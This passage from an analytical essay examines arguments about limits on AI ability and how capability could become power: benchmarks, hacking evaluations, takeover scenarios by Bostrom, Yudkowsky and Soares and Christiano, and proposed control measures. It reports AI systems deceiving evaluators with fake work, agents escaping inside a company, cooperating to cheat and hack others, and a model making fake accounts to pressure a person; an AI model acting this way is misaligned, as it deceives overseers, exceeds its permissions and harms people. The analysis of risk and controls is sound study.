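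Radziwiłł's complaint is about the purpose of mathematics, so it does not count against the ability of a system that helped settle a question that had been open for 167 years. The human contribution is a better reason for caution about that ability. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student, and he chose the approach. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The proof therefore shows what Claude can do with an outstanding guide, and HAWK is better evidence of what it can do without one.

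### Work that AI still fails

The Remote Labor Index measures a more ordinary kind of ability. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网). Human reviewers compare each AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

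When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%. Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

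Fable 5.2 still fails on almost three projects in five. Some failures in the index seem to reflect dishonesty more than a lack of skill. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of an object, and reviewers could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. Project length was also a poor predictor of difficulty for AI, although it predicts difficulty well in programming.

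Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models earned 65% of the available marks on average. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out soon afterwards and now lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

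AI is further behind in physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The forecast assumes that AI does not speed up the design and manufacture of robots, which believers in an intelligence explosion expect it to do.

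People do all this work, so no law of nature prevents a machine from doing it, and none of these failures is evidence that AI must stay below the human level. The Remote Labor Index also cannot provide evidence that AI could go far beyond that level, because a score of 100% would mean only that clients would accept everything the agent produced.

### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave one of the best-known arguments for a lower ceiling in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that every mind is adapted to a particular body and environment, so no mind is intelligent in the abstract. A human brain in the body of an octopus, for example, would probably not survive for long. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, which suggested to him that circumstances limit them more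 than their brains do. He also argued that most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and other people, so a cleverer brain would still have to wait for the civilisation around it to advance.

The results of 2026 support much of Chollet's premise. The Riemann proof relies on many earlier published theorems and on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers wrote over many years. AI's uneven abilities also look like adaptation to an environment, since models are best at mathematics and programming, where developers train them most intensively.

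Chollet's conclusion has held up poorly. He treated culture as a limit on an individual mind, but pretraining gives a model a large part of the written record within months, and thousands of agents can then add to it. Such a group resembles a research community more than a single brain, so it has some of the advantages that he thought only a civilisation could have. His argument is stronger for tasks that require unwritten knowledge or experiments that take years.

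### Chiang on minds that design better minds

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang attacked Good's argument more directly in a *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). Good assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one. Chiang replied that a mind can be intelligent without knowing how to produce greater intelligence. He pointed out that scientists have mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of a roundworm and still do not fully understand how it behaves. People are very far from understanding their own brains well enough to improve on them.

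This part of the argument has fared worst. AI developers do not understand in detail how their models solve problems, but they have built models that are better at mathematics than they are. They did not need to understand intelligence to do this, only to have a training procedure that finds good weights and a way to tell whether the result was better. An AI system that builds its successor can work the same way.

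Chiang's second example, a compiler, is stronger. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a slow compiler produces very fast programs. If it compiles its own code, the result is a fast compiler. But the new compiler produces the same programs as the old one, so repeating the process brings no further gain. Further progress requires a new idea, which the compiler can't produce.

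Some AI loops do stop improving like this, such as an agent that keeps rewriting its tools while its weights stay the same. But an AI system that does research, unlike a compiler, can run experiments and learn from them. If it tries a hundred training methods and three work, it has learned which ones work. Agents already do part of this work at the leading laboratories. Chiang is still right that no AI has designed and trained a better leading model without people, but his reasons for thinking it impossible are now much weaker.

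He also argued that only a whole civilisation improves itself, because progress takes many people building on each other's tools. Like Chollet, he contrasted a civilisation with a single mind, but the contrast is less clear when the AI is a large group of agents.

### Tasks with little room at the top

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Their essay is mainly about how society adopts and controls AI, but they also argue that human ability has always included tools. A person with a computer would seem superhuman to someone from the Stone Age, so the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people who use AI.

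That comparison made sense while people supplied most of the skill, but it has become harder to defend as their share has shrunk. In July, for example, Anthropic described a second cryptographic result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Over three days, the researcher sent Claude only three substantive messages, which contained no cryptography and told it to look for something hard and worth publishing. The messages mattered, because Claude had first said the problem was impossible. But when a person contributes only encouragement and ambition, the AI is hardly a tool in the usual sense.

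Narayanan and Kapoor's second claim is that AI can far outperform people at only a few mental tasks, such as chess. AI's performance in mathematics and cryptography is now evidence against this. But the two examples they chose were predicting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, and they expected AI to do little better than trained people at either.

Forecasting accuracy has a limit because some of the relevant information is missing. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best possible forecaster calls heads on every toss and is right 60% of the time, and greater intelligence cannot raise that figure. An election may likewise depend on a scandal that has not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that skilled forecasters are already close to this kind of limit.

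Hurricane forecasting shows how much room for improvement there can be in a difficult field. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its model could predict a storm's path as accurately as earlier models, but a day or more further ahead. An extra day is very valuable to a city that has to evacuate. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model also predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, whose experts use computer models.

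The weather is chaotic, so small errors in measuring the atmosphere today grow into large forecast errors later. Suppose, for simplicity, that a forecast's error doubles every day. A model that halves the error can forecast one day further ahead. Each additional day requires halving the error again, so ten extra days require an error about a thousand times smaller. No model can fully make up for measurements that nobody took. Trained people with good tools left real room for improvement, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument might suggest, but a forecaster far more intelligent than any person might therefore gain only a few more days.

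Persuasion has a different limit, because the listener can refuse, ask a friend or leave. Even so, AI does better than ordinary people in at least some settings. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a partner in an online chat tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, changed more answers than human partners who earned bonuses for succeeding. However, the human partners were not professional negotiators, and people have much less at stake in a quiz answer than in a vote or a bank transfer. The experiment weakens the claim that people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be, but it does not show that AI could talk anyone into anything.

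### When nobody can check the answer quickly

AI has gone furthest beyond people in mathematics and code-breaking, two fields in which a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Such checks help developers train models and help finished models solve problems. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 99.996%, and Lean can find it among the failures. Now suppose 1% of attempts to write a business strategy are excellent. A thousand attempts will produce about ten excellent strategies, but they are of little use if nobody can tell them from the other 990.

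Even in cryptography, progress slows when checking is hard. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm, because anyone could run it on a weakened version and see whether it recovered the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, because it would need an impossible amount of data. Claude found it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct.

For these reasons, AI could be far better than human experts at mathematics for years while remaining worse than them at management or design. The strongest evidence against a permanent barrier in such fields is the Remote Labor Index, where the best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months even though no program can grade the projects. Skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which models learn on tasks that a program can check, seem to help with work that only people can judge.

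How far this goes will depend partly on whether AI can learn to judge such work itself. The agent that inspected projects in the July tests shows that an AI critic can already be useful. But the AI reviewers tested as replacements for the index's human reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. A model trained to satisfy such reviewers would partly learn to produce work that only looks finished.

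## How greater ability could become power over people

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes even when others resist. It usually rests on property, weapons, legal authority or other people's cooperation, so being good at a task is different from having power. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat still cannot stop someone from unplugging the computer. Heads of government are rarely the cleverest people in their countries, but they have power because soldiers, officials and taxpayers generally do what they ask.

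An AI model begins with none of these. It runs on chips that a company owns and acts through accounts that someone can close. The last step in the argument is that enough ability could make up for these disadvantages. The argument's defenders describe five main routes to power, and most takeover scenarios combine several of them.

### Large numbers of fast copies

A company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI already generates enough tokens for the equivalent of 20 million researchers. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a future in which people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", about twelve for every person alive. He argued that people could not then take the work back, because they would have no other way to get it done, the AI systems could stop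 them from trying, and almost all the workers in the economy would be AIs that opposed the change. People could reach this point without an attack by handing over the work a little at a time.

Copies need chips and electricity, so data centre owners can resist by shutting the copies down. The copies would also have to act together against their operators' wishes, and in 2026 some did. In a post marking a year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Groups of agents chose leaders and cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Patel (2026) interviewed Ajeya Cotra, one of three authors of an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

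Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against building superintelligence, so they have a reason to pick the most alarming details. Still, the incident is evidence that copies can cooperate in ways nobody intended. By their account, OpenAI did not begin to disclose it until the end of July. The agents did not gain control of OpenAI or of a government.

### Breaking into computers

Skill at breaking into computers matters more than most other abilities because it could give an AI the chips, money and machines that the other routes require. The best evidence of this skill comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

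The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but it planted none in Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the main figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
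|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. As recently as April, the best result AISI reported was 3 completions in 10 attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview on a smaller, weakly defended network. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not before seen models do in its networks.

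The test left out much of what protects a real company. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. A setup error also gave the models more access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than the test required.

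Active defenders could make attacks much less likely to succeed. If an attack takes 30 steps and a security team has a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each one, an attacker that would otherwise always succeed gets through only 21% of the time. But at $168 a run, an attacker can afford to try many companies. If it tries ten with equally good security teams, it has about a 91% chance of getting into at least one, provided the teams do not warn each other. Nobody knows the detection rate for an attacker like GPT-6.2 Astra, so RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests that include active defenders.

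Tests on real software and hardware give more mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. The best-protected targets may therefore still be out of reach.

Many real targets are much easier than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) notes that none of the weaknesses involved was new. To gain a foothold on the internet, an AI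 would not need to defeat the best defences, only to find places that lacked them. None of these results tests whether an AI could take over a well-guarded government.

### Money, persuasion and machines

An AI could earn money by selling its work or take it by fraud. Fable 5.2 already does acceptable work on 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so there is a market for its labour. To keep the money, a rogue AI would need accounts that nobody traced to it or people willing to act as its front, and banks, tax authorities and fraud investigators would try to stop it.

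For now, AI companies receive the income from AI labour. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), an interview with the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel summarises why Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years. They make more money from each chip than others can, so they can outbid others for more chips. AI labour can evidently earn money that buys more chips, but people still own the money and the chips.

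To gain power through persuasion, an AI must reach people whose help is useful. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz experiment, an old version of Claude was already more persuasive than ordinary people. More worryingly, during a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. AISI, which ran the test, said in its October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm resulted.

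An AI could gain power by persuading only a few people. If one person in a thousand would hand over a password, an AI that approached 5,000 people would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one who would. But if only 1% of the others reported the approach, the authorities would receive about 50 warnings. Mass persuasion is therefore powerful but hard to hide, unless the AI can tell beforehand who is likely to agree.

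An AI that controlled machines could act in the physical world, but it would have to get past operators, engineers and armed forces, who can disconnect equipment or work it by hand. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the agency announced in *Cyber chief*.

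However, disrupting a power station is much easier than running one, and an AI that caused a blackout might cut power to its own data centres. An AI with access to infrastructure could therefore threaten people more easily than it could govern them. To replace people altogether, it would need large numbers of capable robots. The laundry-folding robots that Erdil expects in 2027 would fall far short of that.

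### A decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the endpoint of these routes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to dominate the world completely. The project might be an AI, a company or a state. It could then form a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that no rival can challenge.

Bostrom thinks that whether the first project to build superintelligence gains such an advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far the project is ahead of its competitors. If the transition from human level to superintelligence takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins, but if it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

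One partial test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and did not use them to rule the world. Bostrom thought an AI might behave differently, because a government has to worry about failure, disagreement among its officials and what the public will accept, while copies of one AI with a shared goal might have fewer such worries. Having a terrible weapon may also not be enough for domination, since the United States had few bombs in those years and could not have occupied the Soviet Union with them.

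In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only when resistance can no longer succeed. If he is right, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety. But the claim is also hard to refute, because good behaviour is as consistent with it as bad behaviour is. Evidence from the models' internal workings, or from their behaviour in situations that show no sign of monitoring, would be more useful than their public conduct.

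### Yudkowsky and Soares on why people would lose

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares give the starkest version of the argument. They say that because nobody understands in detail what training produces, a model's aims will probably differ from those its developers intended. A superintelligence with different aims would have uses for the matter and energy that people depend on and, by the logic of instrumental convergence, a reason to prevent people from interfering. They conclude that people would lose the resulting conflict and die.

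The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable, which copies itself out of the company that made it, obtains money, works through people and eventually releases a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a chess game against Stockfish, in which an ordinary player cannot predict the program's moves but can be sure it will win. So they do not present the story as a forecast of particular events.

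*The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, cites the history of Go as a reason to expect a lopsided contest between AI and people. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Humans could likewise lose their advantage in strategy before institutions had time to respond.

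The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. In chess, both sides begin with the same pieces, but a strong player given an extra queen can beat an excellent program in a slow game. People would begin with every army, factory and power station, so the question is whether greater skill could overcome so large a handicap. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that chess has fixed rules, whereas a superintelligence could find possibilities in nature that science has not discovered. That is plausible for an AI with laboratories and time to experiment, but less so for one that has just escaped and must act through stolen accounts. Their near-certainty about extinction also depends on the AI having harmful aims, which greater ability does not guarantee.

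### Christiano's case for the next twelve months

Christiano holds a less extreme view than Yudkowsky and Soares but expects the danger sooner than most. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's ratings, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he set out his case in lectures in Toronto and in a podcast interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. The argument has six steps:

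1. AI does a growing share of AI research, so the quantity and quality of research labour rise quickly.
2. This produces AI much better than people at almost everything, possibly within a year. Training inside a data centre could be enough, without long experience of the outside world.
3. At some point in so fast a process, developers quite likely lose control of the systems they are producing.
4. Companies and governments may not notice in time, because their methods of assessing risk are immature.
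5. Slowing down is costly, because rivals could steal the models or the methods and continue on their own. For this reason Christiano wants companies to pause some of their research until their security is better.
6. The uncontrolled systems take power.

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises how the last step might happen. Rogue AI agents gain effective control of the company that made them and copy themselves to outside computers. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and finally overthrow the US government. The scenario combines large numbers of agents, hacking and control of infrastructure, and its early stages resemble the Hugging Face incident on a much larger scale.

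The fifth step has the most direct support. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano had also changed his view because of hundreds of mathematical results from the two companies' systems within about a month and METR's findings on the pace of progress at Anthropic. These two developments support the first step more than the sixth. Proving a theorem is evidence of remarkable ability, but it doesn't involve overcoming an opponent's defences.

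Christiano gave several estimates, and they answer different questions. The three-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

| What would happen | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists | One year | No slowdown | About one in three |
| AI takes over | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takes over | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |
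| AI takes over | Three years | Companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |

Patel's summary describes the one-in-three figure as the chance of a superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". That is an estimate of ability, but it is easy to misreport as the chance of an overthrow. Such an AI might not try to take power, either because it had no such aim or because its developers kept it under control. It might also appear so late in the year that nothing had happened by the end of it.

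To estimate the chance that a capable AI would use its power, it is fairer to compare the estimates for development at full speed than to divide 10% by one-third, because those two figures make different assumptions about a slowdown. If "significantly more than 10%" meant 15%, and only a superintelligence could take over, then a superintelligence that appeared within the year would have about a 45% chance of taking over within it. Christiano evidently considers the step from having the ability to take over to using it uncertain but very dangerous.

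Even Christiano's estimate of ability is high compared with others. Erdil's figure for an intelligence explosion is only about 20%, although it covers the whole period before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that progress has been faster than even people who predicted fast progress expected. That is a good reason not to dismiss Christiano's figure, but not a reason to prefer one in three to one in ten.

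### Defenders, rivals and the value of a lead

The most immediate objection to these scenarios is that defenders have AI too. OpenAI gives vetted security workers a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Once everyone has installed a fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw.

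Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, replies that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets an agent change its systems risks cutting off its own wards, whereas an attacker loses little when an attempt fails. Defenders may also have weaker models when an attack comes. In August, OpenAI offered defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, just after delaying the release of the more capable GPT-6 Astra. Sol later failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. If the attacker were a company's newest internal model, everyone outside the company would face a similar disadvantage.

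Rival AI systems might still hold back a rogue AI, as Hanson's side of the old debate would suggest. Several companies have strong models, and each has reason to expose another's rogue system. AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the leading ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in early 2026. It warned that the finding might not hold for the most recent advances.

But rivals do not always protect third parties. The European powers of the nineteenth century competed fiercely, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves. AI systems might similarly gain more from a bargain that harms people than from fighting each other. Models trained by similar methods could also share the same flaws. According to Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil had an important disagreement in November about how well future AIs would treat people, and whether the good behaviour of most current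 models is a guide to this.

The need for physical action gives people more time, because factories and robot armies take years to build, and satellites and inspectors can see them. An AI could avoid this delay by using people, much as the leaders of a coup take command of an existing army instead of raising their own. It could pay them, deceive them or give orders through officials who had come to rely on it. But an AI that needs people to run the power stations would risk losing its electricity if it killed them or provoked a general strike. The slowness of physical work is therefore a better argument against early extinction than against an early loss of control.

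At the recent pace of progress, a lead of a few months is probably too short to be decisive. But if ten years' worth of progress happened in one year, a competitor six months behind would be five years behind in ability, which is most of the distance from GPT-2 to o3. The leader would still have to turn that ability into control of people and machines within those few months, while keeping its methods secret. Christiano's fifth step counts against a lasting lead, because security poor enough to make a slowdown dangerous would also let competitors catch up by stealing from the leader.

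### When a small group of people holds the power

A decisive advantage could also belong to a few people whose AI does exactly what they ask. Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs thousands of people to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Obedient AI could remove this check by doing much of the work of analysts, officials, police and eventually soldiers.

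The group would need access to a very capable model without its safeguards, enough chips to run it widely, and some way to hide the plan from colleagues. The Zero Energy test gives some idea of how useful a model without safeguards would be. AISI could examine Astra's full hacking ability because the safeguards were off, and people inside an AI company can arrange the same access for themselves. The concentration of compute in two companies would make it easier to get enough chips. Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel could not settle whether anything would counter the forces centralising the industry.

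Boards, employees, outside auditors and competing companies would resist a group that tried to seize power with AI, and so would governments, unless the group was itself the government. A head of state who commands an army and can demand access to the best models is closer to seizing power than a company's managers are. No group has yet seized power with AI, so the evidence consists of AI's abilities and the small number of people who control them.

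Christiano's one-in-three estimate applies to a coup by people using AI as much as to a rogue AI, because it concerns whether the ability would exist, not who would direct it. Better methods of making AI obey its operators would reduce the danger from rogue systems but make the same AI more useful to someone planning a coup. Protecting against a coup would require limits on the operators, such as having several independent people approve any use of a model without safeguards and keeping records that no single faction can erase.

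## The case that institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because firms, hospitals and courts change far more slowly than models do, and that people can stay in control throughout. They dispute the assumption, made in most takeover scenarios, that once an AI can do something, it will soon be doing it on a scale that matters. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

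"AI as Normal Technology" presents the idea that AI is a normal technology as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. This combination makes the idea hard to test. If people lost control of an important AI system in 2030, that could mean the prediction was wrong or that people had ignored the advice.

### From a new model to a changed workplace

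The essay draws on the theory of how inventions spread. In a 2025 interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan divided the process into four stages. The table adds examples and obstacles from the slides for Narayanan's World Bank talk that year.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same few ideas |
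| Product development | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Making an impressive ability reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning what the tool does well and where it is unsafe |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each team | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and professional norms |

Better models mainly speed up invention. If a firm with 1,000 employees relied on an AI that gets 95% of salary payments right, it would pay 50 of them the wrong amount every month. Someone has to build the checks that make the model usable for payroll, and the firm then has to reorganise its accounts department around the new system.

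Narayanan gave O'Reilly the example of AI that could write complex business software from a single request. It would then make no sense to sell one product to thousands of clients and expect them all to adjust to it. Developers would instead work with each client and generate what a particular team needed. Narayanan expects this change to take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how fast AI improves.

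The argument for slow effects can be put in four steps:

1. AI benefits or harms people when someone uses it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Using it for important work requires reliable products, trained staff, reorganised firms and often new laws.
3. Better models do little to speed up these changes.
4. Large effects therefore take decades, even if models improve quickly.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect better models to make little difference because many of the limits on AI are outside the AI system. The system can't remove these limits by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise are obvious. Engineers know how to build something better, but replacing the old system requires many organisations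 to act together.

This is why they told readers not to find their view more convincing just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough the next day would not have counted against it. Their theory is about the gap between what models can do and the effect they have, so it could be right however capable the models become.

### How electricity changed the factory

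Electricity is their main historical example. Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. But in 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that turned a steel shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep the shafts short. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and building, which brought only small gains.

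The big improvement came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. A digest of the economist Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo & the Computer* lists the advantages. Without heavy shafts overhead, buildings could be lighter and cheaper. Factories could spread out on one floor, with machines arranged in the order materials reached them, and workers could repair one section while the others kept running. Devine concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labour and capital. By 1930 electricity supplied 80% of the power in American manufacturing, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

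Engineers had understood the potential by 1900, but owners had good reasons to wait. Suppose an old steam factory costs $10,000 a year to run, an electric one costs $8,000, and a new building costs $50,000. An owner who already has a working factory would need 25 years to recover the cost of the building. One who has to build a factory anyway saves $2,000 a year from the start. The best electric factories did appear first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco and transport equipment.

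Steam power was also slow to benefit the economy. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains to the British economy came only after 1830, as the IMF (2025) recounts. The industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise its overall productivity.

These examples show that a clearly superior technology can still take decades to change an economy, but they are weaker evidence about how long AI will take. A factory owner needed a new building to get the most from electricity, whereas a firm can often use a new AI model over the internet on the computers it already has. AI can also help with the reorganisation itself by drafting new procedures, rewriting old software and training staff, which an electric motor could not do. The better AI gets at such work, the more it might speed up reorganisation,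 though it still cannot pass a law or make a hospital's managers trust it.

### Controlling power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor say a reader can accept their case for human control without accepting their case for slow economic change, and vice versa. They begin the case for control by defining power as the ability to change one's environment. A very intelligent AI has little power if it needs permission to spend money, alter records or operate machines. They would therefore restrict what AI systems can do and rely less on giving them good intentions.

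They doubt that training a model to refuse harmful requests can ever be the main defence, because harm often depends on facts the model does not have. The same persuasive email could be honest marketing or part of a fraud. Better defences act later, when an email provider filters suspicious messages or a bank checks an unusual payment.

Their means of controlling an AI system come mostly from ordinary engineering and computer security. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies:

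- Restricted permissions, which security engineers call "least privilege", let it order from approved suppliers up to a fixed sum, but not change a supplier's bank details.
- Monitoring compares each order with the hospital's usual needs and alerts staff to strange ones.
- A circuit breaker stops all orders if spending suddenly reaches ten times the normal level.
- A fail-safe returns the hospital to its previous ordering system if the agent stops working.
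- Auditors check the records later for patterns that nobody noticed at the time.

For the most important parts, engineers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program cannot do certain things.

These methods avoid the workload of having a person approve every decision. If the agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and each takes a minute to review, reviewing them all takes more than 33 hours a day. The hospital would have to hire four or five full-time reviewers or let one person approve orders without reading them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems that require such approval either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to less safe competitors. They predict instead that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

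Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that control without alignment does not "even seem particularly hard". Events in 2026 have made that difficult to defend. Restricted permissions work only as long as the software enforcing them does, and the newest models are very good at finding flaws in software. In the Zero Energy test, they broke through a hardened network with automated security controls. Agents also broke loose inside OpenAI, which has more relevant expertise than almost any hospital. These failures show that controls need to withstand an intelligent opponent, so the system's intelligence matters more than the essay allowed. They do not show that layered controls are useless, because the test had no active defenders and OpenAI's agents did not take over the company.

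### What changed by November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani when the three founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society.

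Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They say it includes many heads of AI companies and, to their surprise, some of the industry's harshest critics, who focus on slowing AI down because they also think institutions will be unable to cope. The other group treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues object that this can block real improvements, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

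Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI cut discovery to a day, the wait for patients would fall only from twelve years to about eight. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could approve good drugs faster, questions that people who treat existing institutions as fixed often don't reach.

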